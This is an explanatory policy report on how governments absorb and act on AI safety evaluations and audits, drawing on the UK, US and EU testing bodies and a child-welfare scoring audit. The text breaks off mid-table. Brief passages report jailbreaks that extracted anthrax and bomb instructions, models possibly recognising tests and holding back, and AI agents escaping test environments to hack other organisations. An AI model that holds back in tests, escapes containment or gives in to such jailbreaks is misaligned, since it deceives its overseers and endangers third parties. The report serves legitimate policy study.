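# National Capacity to Use AI Safety Evaluation, Auditing and Incident Response

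## What does it mean for a government to absorb AI safety work?

AI safety work consists of testing and examining AI systems and handling emergencies involving them, to find out whether they cause harm and to prevent or limit it. The companies that build AI do much of this work, and universities, private auditors and AI safety institutes do the rest. An AI safety institute is a government body, under whatever name, that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks. According to *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy blog, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Singapore had set one up by the middle of that year, and ten countries and the European Union had announced a network for sharing results.

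Most governments encounter AI safety work as a document that a ministry or regulator receives after somebody else, often abroad, has run the test. Whether anything then changes depends on officials who can understand the document, get it to someone with the power to decide, and see the decision through. Many countries lack such officials even where the political will exists. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, lists gaps in skills, institutions, infrastructure and financing.

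### Evaluations, audits and incident response

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers might give a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) fifty tasks based on real computer break-ins, count how many it completes, then try to get around its refusals and count again. Developers, AI safety institutes and specialist firms produce evaluations. Developers, ministries, regulators and sometimes the public read them. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that some tests that bear on national security are open only to government bodies with the necessary clearance.

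An audit is an independent examination of a specific AI system that produces documented findings. The system is usually deployed, meaning it is at work on real people or tasks, but it may also be close to deployment. For example, a national audit office might examine the software that a welfare agency uses to pick claimants for fraud checks. It might compare the software's picks with the case files and find that part-time workers are flagged twice as often as other claimants without more fraud being caught. Audit offices, private firms and academic teams all conduct audits. The findings go to the agency that runs the software, and may also go to its minister, a regulator or parliament.

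Incident response covers detecting, reporting, containing, investigating and learning from an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's triage software starts to rank chest pain as a low priority after an update. Nurses notice, the hospital switches the software off and reports the fault, the vendor traces it, and the health ministry warns every other hospital with the same version. The ministry receives information that the hospital and the vendor produce, but it also has to act while the event is still under way, and it may have only hours to do so, compared with the weeks available to the reader of an evaluation.

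### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, argued that firms do research partly to make their own discoveries and partly to stay able to learn from competitors, universities and government laboratories. This disputed, for companies, economists' long-held view that published research was close to a free good, which anyone could use. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) defined absorptive capacity as the ability to "recognize the value of new information, assimilate it ...". The definition fits a government well enough if the commercial ends are left out.

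Cohen and Levinthal claim that this ability depends mostly on what the organisation already knows. Their argument starts with individuals, who store new facts by linking them to old ones and so learn faster in subjects they already know something about. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who began with LISP.

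When outside knowledge is hard to follow, a few people in an organisation tend to become gatekeepers, who watch the field and explain it to their colleagues. The colleagues still need enough background to understand the explanations, so a ministry with one excellent AI adviser whom nobody else there can understand has little absorptive capacity.

Dreyfus, in *Industry Cohesion & Knowledge Sharing*, an MIT seminar paper, restates the 1989 model as a single equation:

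z = M + γ(θΣMⱼ + T)

- z is the knowledge a firm gains in a given period.
- M is the firm's investment in its own research.
- ΣMⱼ is the research of all the other firms in the industry, and θ is the fraction of it that leaks out.
- T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research.
- γ is the firm's absorptive capacity: the fraction of the available outside knowledge that it can actually use.

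Both fractions run from 0 to 1. The important assumption is that γ rises with M, quickly at first and then more slowly. If K stands for the outside knowledge within reach (everything in the bracket), the equation shortens to z = M + γK. A firm whose γ is zero learns only from its own research, however much others publish.

Suppose two agencies receive the same outside report, worth 100 units of knowledge if fully used. Agency A has done 1 unit of related work itself, and Agency B has done 10. Dreyfus calculates γ as 1 − e^(−M/d), where d measures how difficult the material is. With d set at 10, the results are as follows.

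| | Own work (M) | Share it can use (γ) | Gained from the report | Total (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 1 | 0.095 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Agency B | 10 | 0.632 | 63.2 | 73.2 |

The units are arbitrary and the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. Agency B did 9 more units of work and ended up nearly 63 units ahead, mostly because it could absorb more of a report that both agencies had. A second report of the same kind would give Agency A another 9.5 units. One more unit of its own work would give it almost as much (about 8.6 units) from the first report, and would also help it absorb every later report.

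One weakness of the 1989 equation matters particularly for governments. Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, object that γ, the share of outside knowledge absorbed, does not depend on how much outside knowledge there is. An agency with three analysts would absorb the same share of four hundred reports as of one hundred, which is hard to believe. They also discuss a later formula by Kamien and Zang that avoids this problem. With difficulty set at 0.5 and the agency's own work at 4, that formula has the agency absorbing 10 units out of 100 but only 20 out of 400, so the share falls by half.

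Leahy and Neary also object to Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that the harder the material, the more an extra unit of own research adds to absorption. They argue that this cannot hold at every level of difficulty, because near the point where nobody can absorb anything, a little more research adds nothing. Consistent with this, doubling the report's difficulty in the example (to d = 20) reduces the gain from Agency A's next unit of work from about 8.6 units to 4.6. A clearer report may therefore help a weak agency facing very hard material more than one extra hire would. Cohen and Levinthal allow for this themselves, since they accept that a firm's own research makes no difference to what it absorbs when outside knowledge comes in a form that needs no special expertise.

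Cohen and Levinthal tested the basic idea on 1,719 business units of 318 American firms, combining research spending from 1975 to 1977 with a survey of laboratory managers. They reasoned that basic science is harder for a firm to use than applied science because nobody tailors it to the firm's needs. If firms do research in order to learn, those that depend on basic science should therefore spend more on research, and the study found that they did. In one of the estimates, the relevance of basic science to an industry had a coefficient of 0.189 on research spending as a share of sales, against −0.080 for applied science. This support is indirect because the data show what firms spent, not what they learned. Later studies support the same conclusion, including one cited by Leahy and Neary that covers industries in thirteen OECD countries.

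Two further consequences matter for governments. First, firms can hire or contract for expertise, but Cohen and Levinthal think this works only up to a point, because much of what makes outside knowledge usable is familiarity with the organisation's own routines and needs. A consultant may understand a model evaluation but not know which official can suspend a contract. The second consequence is what they call lockout. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to notice that the field has become important, and catching up gets harder each year, so it may rationally never return.

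Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, apply the same logic to countries. Those near the frontier of knowledge gain from each advance, while those with little absorptive capacity cannot use it and fall further behind. The paper also describes an opposing effect, in which a country far behind has more to copy and each step of catching up is larger. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between AI safety work and economic growth.

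### What changes when the learner is a state

Cohen and Levinthal built their model for firms, and their data include no public bodies. In a government, the closest equivalent to M, a firm's own investment in R&D, is probably hands-on work such as running small tests, repeating other people's evaluations and investigating past failures. One can reasonably infer from the theory that such work raises an agency's γ, the share of outside knowledge it can absorb and use, but the regressions on American manufacturers do not show this.

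A state can also pass laws to expand the outside knowledge within its reach, whereas a firm is limited by its rivals' patents and secrecy. The EU's AI Office can demand information from companies that provide AI models and penalise them under the AI Act, while other institutes in 2024 depended more on voluntary access, as *AI Safety Institutes* describes. Such powers raise K but not γ, so an agency with strong legal powers and few technical staff may collect many documents it cannot understand.

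Governments may also have less incentive than firms to use what they learn. In the model, more knowledge raises a firm's earnings, and a firm that learns badly loses ground to its competitors, but a ministry that ignores a finding may suffer no consequences. Research on British public bodies suggests how serious this problem can be. *Absorptive Capacity in a Non-Market Environment* (Harvey, Skelcher and colleagues, 2010) applied the concept to public organisations that perform poorly. *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations* (Butler and Ferlie, 2019) draws on that work to argue that such bodies often respond badly even to public information about their own failings.

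(Readers who come from development economics should know that an older literature there gives "absorptive capacity" another meaning, namely that new investment becomes less productive as a country invests faster.)

### Taking knowledge in and using it

An organisation can understand a finding and still do nothing with it. Zahra and George (2002), in a review also titled *Absorptive Capacity*, therefore divide the concept in two. Potential capacity covers acquiring outside knowledge and assimilating it, which means analysing and understanding it. Realised capacity covers transformation, which combines the new knowledge with what the organisation already knows and does, and exploitation, which uses the result. They connect the two with "social integration mechanisms", such as regular meetings or shared information systems, which spread what a few people know to the rest of the organisation.

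A hospital trust in the north of England shows some of what the second half involves. *Absorptive Capacity* (Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues, 2008) followed the trust, which had about 2,500 employees, after its official performance rating fell from two stars to none in 2002. A new chief executive arrived in 2003 and dismissed more than half of the directors within three days. She brought in people with strong outside connections, including the head of the unit that collected performance data from every trust in the region. She also interviewed most of the 120 senior doctors and set up weekly meetings where managers shared what they had heard from outside. The trust gained a star in each of the next two years.

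Easterby-Smith and colleagues conclude that much of what happens to knowledge inside an organisation depends on power. Formal roles gave people access to outside information, but across the three cases, its use depended mostly on whether particular people won arguments. Evidence from one trust is not enough to prove this, and a star rating is an imperfect measure of learning, especially for a team that included the region's former head of performance assessment. One of the trust's own managers called it "a copying organization". But the directors who left had worked in the same health system with the same published targets, so lack of access to information is a poor explanation of the earlier failure.

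Butler and Ferlie disagree with Zahra and George about where the difficulty lies. They worked with an English police force and a local education partnership that were developing a project management tool, and found that routines could block new knowledge at every stage, including the earliest. Each time, skilled project managers who knew the organisation had to overcome these obstacles. If this holds more widely, a government cannot take in findings first and decide how to use them later.

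### From a finding to a checked action

For AI safety work, the process has five steps. The audit of the welfare agency's fraud software illustrates them.

1. The welfare agency receives the audit finding, and it reaches an office with some responsibility for the software.
2. Someone there understands it, including how sure the auditors are and what they did not examine.
3. That person passes it to someone with authority over the software, in a form on which they can decide.
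4. The person with authority acts, for instance by suspending the checks on part-time workers.
5. Someone checks whether the action took place and whether it worked.

The first two steps match Zahra and George's potential capacity, the third matches their integration mechanisms, and the fourth matches realised capacity. A reasoned decision to leave the software alone also counts as action at the fourth step, but a report that nobody answers does not. Zahra and George's model has no equivalent of the fifth step. A firm may need this step less, because sales and profits eventually show whether a change worked. A welfare agency gets no such signal, so somebody has to check.

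A finding leads to a checked action only if every step in the chain succeeds. If each of the five steps succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of findings end in a checked action (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An agency will therefore usually gain more by improving its weakest step than by improving its strongest.

Absorptive capacity overlaps with state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do, but a public body can have one without the other. A tax authority might be able to enforce any order nationwide but employ nobody who can interpret a model evaluation, while a small technical unit might interpret the evaluation well but have no power over anyone. Absorptive capacity matters most from the first step to the fourth, and state capacity at the fourth and fifth.

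The capacity to produce evaluations is different from the capacity to use them. A country can use tests that it could not have run itself. One way to do so is what regulators call reliance, which means basing one's own decision on the assessment of a trusted foreign or international body. Aghion and Jaravel draw a similar distinction between innovating at the frontier and adopting what others have invented. They treat both as investments, and report that research education did more for growth in American states near the productivity frontier, while two-year colleges did more in states further behind. By analogy, a country far from the AI frontier might do better to train many competent readers of tests than a few builders of new ones. But the two capacities are connected, because in Cohen and Levinthal's model, doing some of the work oneself is what makes other people's work usable. Anyone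 who consults a readiness index, which ranks or grades countries on how prepared they are to use or govern AI, therefore needs to check which of these capacities it measures.

### Three questions in dispute

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about whether a government needs strong institutions before it begins. If courts, budgets and the civil service are weak, a finding may stall at the fourth step however well someone has read it. A new AI office in that setting may also copy the form of a capable institution without the function (isomorphic mimicry) or break under tasks it takes on too early (premature load bearing). The lockout argument is a reason not to wait, since the ability to learn about a field comes largely from working in it.

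Another dispute concerns how far governments can build on what they already have. Many run digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that other services depend on. Many also have a computer emergency response team (CERT), which handles cybersecurity incidents for the country or for one sector. If absorptive capacity grows out of related knowledge, these seem like natural places to start. But it is unclear how closely their knowledge relates to AI safety, since a team that can contain a computer virus may not know how to assess a biased welfare score.

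A government could place this capacity in a separate specialist institute, which can gather scarce experts and give them enough hands-on work to raise γ. But a separate institute also separates the people who understand a finding from the ministries that have to act on it. The hospital trust's new chief executive took the opposite approach, bringing people with outside knowledge into the group that made the decisions.

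## What does a government need in order to use a safety evaluation?

The five steps from a finding to a checked action begin when a government receives a document. A government that runs its own evaluations must first get access to the model, choose which dangers to test for, run and score the tests, and work out how uncertain the result is. It then has to brief a decision-maker, carry out the decision and test again. Governments that only read other people's evaluations still need a few officials who understand this work, because it is easy to misread a result without knowing how the testers got it.

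### Getting the model and choosing the risks

Anyone can test a model that is already on sale. To find problems before the public encounters them, a government needs access before release, which requires either the developer's agreement or a law requiring access. To get agreement, it needs senior contacts at a handful of companies, lawyers who can negotiate confidentiality terms, and computers secure enough for the developer to trust them with an unreleased product. Testers also benefit from a version without the usual refusals, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do.

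The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has had to rely on developers agreeing to give it access to their models. *MPs on AI* (Rowe) describes a parliamentary report according to which some developers did not give AISI their models for testing before release in its first year, despite a commitment at a summit the previous November. By March 2026 AISI had access agreements with the major developers and had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, the science and technology department (DSIT, 2026). However, AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their leading models, according to a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express.

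No team can test for everything, so AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour. It recruits from intelligence agencies and universities as well as technology companies. This helps it choose tests, because someone who has investigated real break-ins knows which obstacles stop attackers. The most useful contacts for choosing tests are domestic organisations such as water companies, hospitals and banks, which know what they would find hardest to withstand. A country that copies AISI's list saves effort, but it may miss a danger of its own, such as fraud against users of mobile payments in a language that foreign testers don't read.

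### Running and scoring the tests

Governments can easily get software for running tests, but people and computing time are harder to get. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI gives away its testing platform, Inspect, and that several other national institutes already use it.

AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join. In the United States, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a congressional hearing that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

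Computing time matters because a test run on a small computing budget can make a model look safer than it is. In July 2026, AISI warned that readers of cyber risk estimates should consider the computing budget behind them, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026).

The testers' persistence affects the result in much the same way. The New York Times watched four AISI specialists ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. It refused, so they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions, and eventually it gave them a full recipe. In another attempt, it took about six hours to extract hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. A team that stopped after one hour might have reported that the chatbot's safeguards held.

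Testers also have to decide what counts as success, preferably before they start. One AISI test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. If only complete attacks count, a model that reaches step 31 every time scores zero, the same as a model that fails at the first step. Testers can avoid this by reporting the furthest step reached as well as the number of complete attacks.

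### Three successes in ten attempts

Suppose a government institute tests whether a new model can carry out a simulated attack on a water company's network. The model makes ten attempts, each from a fresh start, and completes the attack in three. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30%. But ten attempts are a small sample, so the true rate, the share it would complete over thousands of attempts under the same conditions, could be much higher or lower.

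Statisticians express this with a 95% interval. One standard version, the Wilson interval, has these limits:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

- p is the observed share of successes, here 0.3.
- n is the number of attempts, here 10.
- z is 1.96, the value that corresponds to 95%.

The interval runs from about 11% to 60%. Another common method gives 7% to 65% from the same data, so two reports with slightly different intervals may be based on the same results. More attempts narrow the interval, but slowly.

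| Successes | Attempts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 3 | 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 | 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 27% to 33% |

Running ten times as many attempts costs roughly ten times as much but makes the interval only about three times narrower. As the first row shows, a model that failed all ten attempts might still succeed more than a quarter of the time.

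Officials may underestimate the danger of a 30% success rate if they overlook that attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With q at 0.3, ten attempts give a 97% chance of success. Even with q at 0.11, the bottom of the interval, the chance is 69%. A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only where the first failure would alert the defenders and end the attack.

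The interval allows only for luck across the ten attempts. The 95% means that if the institute repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate for that test. The rate against a real water company may be below 11% if the simulated network had no security staff watching it. It may be above 60% if real attackers would spend far more on computing, or if the model recognised that it was in a test and held back. AISI has a research programme on whether models recognise tests and hold back.

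The result also does not show how much difference the model makes. Skilled hackers could presumably carry out this attack already. A minister needs to know whether the model lets unskilled people do it, or lets skilled people do it much faster. To find out, the testers would have to compare people working with and without the model.

A brief can avoid these errors and still be short. It could report that the model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, using a stated computing budget and with its refusals switched off, and that its true success rate in this test is probably between 11% and 60%. It would add that someone who could keep trying would probably succeed within ten attempts. It would also give the main gaps in the evidence, which are that the testers did not check whether real defenders would notice the attack and that the version on sale may refuse some of these requests.

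### From the result to a decision

Whoever delivers the brief needs enough standing to get a meeting within days and enough technical knowledge to answer questions there. The first question will probably be what the government should do. A sensible way to answer is to check whether the right decision would be different at 11% than at 60%. If it would not, the uncertainty hardly matters and more testing would waste time.

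A warning to critical services is the easiest case. A rate of 11% is enough to justify telling water companies to separate their control systems from their office networks, because the warning costs little and most of them would benefit even if the model turned out to be weak. The government needs a cybersecurity agency that has an up-to-date contact list and that the companies have some reason to listen to, but it doesn't need a new law.

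Procurement decisions depend more on the intended use. A ministry may care little about the model's hacking ability if it wants the model to draft letters, but it should care a lot if the model will have access to internal networks. The ministry could insist on tighter permissions, ask the vendor for evidence on the safeguards, or choose another product. To do so, it needs a contracting officer who knows the evaluation result exists and has the authority to write conditions into the contract.

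Release is the hardest of the three. Delaying a product that many people would use has serious drawbacks, and a government might reasonably accept release if the true rate were 11% but want to stop it if the rate were 60%. Another 90 attempts are worth paying for here. If the observed rate stayed at 30%, the interval would narrow to 22–40%. But the developer may be planning to release the model within the week, so the adviser also has to know how long the extra attempts would take. Unless the law gives the government a say over release, it can only use the answer to try to persuade the developer.

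Suppose the developer then adds a safeguard, and the institute tests again and gets no successes in ten attempts. If the safeguard did nothing and the true rate was still 11%, this result would happen about 31% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Retesting therefore needs more attempts than the first test did, along with continued access and staff who remember how they set up the original. The institute also has to keep some of its tasks secret, because a developer that knew them could fix only those tasks and leave the general weakness in place.

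### Three government testers in late 2026

AISI is one of three public bodies whose recent experience shows what happens when some of these requirements are missing. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing about it uses the older name. The third is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. (National authorities in the member states enforce the Act for most other AI systems.)

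| | Staff | How it gets models | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement | Nothing |
| CAISI (US) | Less than a third of AISI's | By agreement | Nothing |
| AI Office (EU) | 140, of whom 40 work on AI safety | By law, since August 2026 | Corrective measures and fines |

AISI has influence but no authority. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and security experts widely cited the findings it published six days after the announcement. AISI also has unusually good connections inside the British government. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written in mid-2026, describes AISI's work with the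 National Cyber Security Centre and notes that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

In September, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not supply its Mythos 5.1 model, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, its director told a parliamentary committee in a letter quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI's access returned after 17 days but conclude that AISI can no longer take it for granted.

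British MPs drew a similar conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. The committee wants ministers to set the acceptable level of risk, AISI to supply the evidence, and a separate regulator to enforce the result, with the power to delay or prohibit a model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in August that the government would consider a law requiring testing before release if it proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

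CAISI has the expertise but, by most accounts, has had little effect on decisions. Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT 5.6. CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on the Anthropic model's technical capabilities, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a contest for influence among presidential advisers, the Treasury secretary and business leaders.

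The administration also weakened CAISI directly. In April it removed a new director after four days, and in June it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The next director resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that CAISI still had no permanent leader and that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in the report fear that politics or industry pressure will shape CAISI's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money, and both groups could be right.

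The AI Office has strong legal powers but weaker technical capacity, almost the reverse of CAISI. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The staffing figures in the table above come from Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission supplied them when asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models.

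The AI Office first used its powers in late August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information. Some requests asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate the model.

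In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about episodes in which their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January, although a spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information. The companies may have a legal defence, since some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

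The slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission describes technical talks with providers as its "first tool of choice", both before and after August. Four months is also too short to judge a regulator. But nobody yet knows whether the AI Office can run a demanding evaluation of its own and defend the result against a company with many more specialists.

### What the UK institute costs

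Published figures for AISI's funding include £60 million, £66 million, £240 million and £360 million. Government documents explain the first three. DSIT's research budget for 2025/26 allocated AISI £66 million. DSIT's later published plans give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million over the four years. The £240 million figure dates from the government's 2025 Spending Review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported.

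AISI's annual budget of about £66 million came before the £240 million and is not part of it. Together they make £306 million over five years. The annual budget is falling, by about 9% in the first year and then further in real terms if prices rise. Journalists have sometimes quoted these figures without the periods they cover. Mint's *AI oversight*, for example, refers to £240 million received in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million, which reads as though AISI had both at once.

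The £360 million figure comes from the New York Times article, which does not break it down. It exceeds the five-year total by £54 million. Spending between 2023 and early 2025 may account for the difference, but the published allocations are not enough to confirm this.

Comparisons with the United States vary for similar reasons. The Associated Press reports that AISI's budget is about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. At the exchange rate in the New York Times article, £60 million is about $80 million, or eight times CAISI's regular $10 million. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan spread over two years, which brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million for 2026. AISI's £66 million (about $88 million) is 5.9 times that. Both ratios are therefore consistent with the official figures.

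A bill in Congress would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the hearing that CAISI needed closer to $100 million a year, slightly more than AISI's budget.

### Which part is scarce

The comparison suggests that, of the three requirements, rich countries most lack a way to get test results to the people who make decisions. Experts are expensive by public-sector pay standards, but £60 million a year is a small sum for a national government. Legal power takes political effort, but the EU has shown that a legislature can grant it. Neither expertise nor legal power guarantees that anyone with authority will consider a test result.

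The United States is the clearest case because its government had both capable testers, at CAISI, and the power to act, through Commerce Department export controls strong enough to take a leading model off the market. If Transformer's account is right, the government used that power without much help from the testers, who worked in the same department. That would put the failure at the third of the five steps, between the people who understood the finding and the people who could act on it.

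Transformer's account of CAISI's role relies partly on two unnamed sources. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials ignored CAISI's findings or considered them and legitimately gave more weight to something else. CAISI no longer publishes, so outsiders cannot compare what it found with what the government did.

Ministers may also listen to AISI because of its expertise, as it has several times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. If so, Congress could solve much of CAISI's problem with a larger budget. Transformer doubts this because CAISI's duties have no basis in statute and neither federal officials nor AI companies have to follow its advice. The events of 2026 support that doubt, since more money would not have prevented the removal of a director after four days. A law setting out CAISI's role might have made the removal harder, but it could not make a president's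 advisers read CAISI's reports.

The British route also has a weakness, because the ministers it reaches have no legal power to stop a release. AISI has not yet had to use its good connections to convey a finding that a developer strongly disputed. If it did, the prime minister might fully understand the result but be able to do little more than contact the company.

The effect of a legal power depends on which government holds it. A company that defies the AI Office risks a fine based on its worldwide turnover and trouble in one of the world's largest markets. If a small country copied the AI Act, developers might choose not to sell there. Even in Britain, a law compelling access might not have prevented the interruption in September, because American companies would have had to choose between obeying the law and following a request from the White House.

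For a government with no testers, the order is different. It first needs a few people who can understand a finding well enough to explain it to a minister. But the three decisions in the water company example suggest that it may not need much legal power at first. Almost any government can issue warnings and set purchasing conditions, and only the decision on release requires authority over the developer.

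### What a small team can do without power

A testing body can also work directly with developers, who have their own reasons to fix a weakness before customers or criminals find it. The testers report the flaw, the developer repairs it, and the testers try again. Because this skips most of the chain described above, some people would object that the description puts too much weight on ministers.

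AISI's record supports this argument. Its red team, which simulates attacks, tells companies what it finds, and the team's leader, Xander Davies, says that companies try to fix the problems and report back. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that AISI's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number in the dozens. Developers have provided some confirmation. In the document it published about GPT 5.6, OpenAI credited AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and Anthropic did the same for Mythos and Fable.

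A small team can sometimes do this work. The one that extracted the anthrax recipe had four members. Some of the work doesn't need privileged access. Academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-making instructions by writing their requests as poetry. A small country could support a group like that in a university and report its findings, although flaws in a public product would be found only after the danger had begun.

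The evidence is weaker on how much safer the models become. Most of it comes from AISI, its parent department and the companies, which all have an interest in showing that the arrangement works. The number of vulnerabilities found doesn't show how many were fixed. AISI has also found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so repairs to one model have not kept serious flaws out of the next. In the same documents where they credited AISI, the companies mentioned no vulnerabilities found by CAISI. This suggests that skilled staff alone are not enough here either, though CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not attribute to it.

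This route also works only for flaws that a developer is willing to fix. Blocking a particular trick costs a company little. But a high success rate on the water company test might suggest that the model is too capable to release safely. Addressing that could mean giving up months of sales, and a testing body with no legal power and no minister's support can only ask the company to do it.

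## What does a government need in order to act on an audit?

A ministry that uses AI to score families or rank patients has more power over the system than a testing body has over a frontier model, because the ministry usually runs or pays for the system and can change it or switch it off. But it may not know which systems it has or whether they work, and it may not want anyone to read findings about its own decisions.

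### Four kinds of audit

fAIr LAC's *Glosario inteligencia artificial* (2022), a glossary from an initiative of the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), divides algorithmic audits into two groups. The institution that designs and uses the system does an internal audit, and an outside firm or institution does an external one. External auditors differ so much in what they can see and publish that it makes sense to divide them further.

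| Kind | Who does the work | What they can see | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (first-party) | Staff of the organisation that builds or uses the system | Potentially everything | The organisation |
| Commissioned (second-party) | An outside auditor hired by the user, developer or funder | Whatever the client agrees to share | Usually the client |
| Independent (third-party) | Academics or campaign groups with no contract | Public information, their own tests, or what a court orders | The auditor |
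| Public audit office | State auditors who report to parliament | Government records | The audit office |

Independent auditors have the most freedom to publish their findings, but they also have the most trouble getting access to the systems they want to audit. Amnesty International tried to audit software that the Indian state of Telangana uses in its welfare system, but could not get access to it and published its method and human rights findings instead. In Buenos Aires, technical experts got access to the city's facial recognition system only after a constitutional lawsuit. The system could legally be used to search only for people on a list of fugitives, but the experts found that officials had used it to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. A judge declared the system unconstitutional.

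All four kinds depend on somebody knowing that the system exists, so a government needs an inventory of systems. The auditor then needs data on outcomes as well as predictions. A list of the families that a program flagged can't show how accurate the program is until someone compares it with what happened to those families and to the ones it did not flag. Somebody in the ministry has to understand the resulting error rates. A rule that the ministry must answer each finding in writing makes the report harder to ignore. Publishing the findings and answers lets outsiders check both.

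### A child-welfare score in Latin America

An audit from 2019 and 2020 shows how much a ministry may have to understand. The auditing firm Eticas examined a model that scores children's risk for a Latin American country's national childhood alert system. The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit, and Eticas worked for the ministry responsible for social and family policy. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings but withholds the country's name for confidentiality.

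The model uses 280 variables about each child and the child's parents, siblings, household and surroundings. The dataset covers 3.9 million children and combines seven administrative sources, including the census, school records and criminal records. Every month the system produces priority lists for childhood offices in pilot municipalities, with alerts for children whose estimated risk is in the top 5%.

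The system is supposed to find children whose rights are at risk. No register records that directly, so the developers used a proxy, entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. They chose it because the model could predict it better than the other four candidates. Many children suffer severe harm without entering such a programme, because it is full, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore flags children who resemble the agency's past cases and misses those whom the state has always overlooked.

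The developers' headline figure for the model was an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.94. This means that if one picks at random a child who entered the programme and a child who did not, the model gives the first child the higher score 94% of the time. At the threshold for alerts, however, the model detected only 73% of the children who entered the programme.

### What the figures mean for a ministry

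About 3 in every 1,000 children enter the programme. The following calculation is illustrative, because it applies the audit's rates to all 3.9 million children, but the lists went only to pilot areas.

| | Calculation | Children |
|---|---|---|
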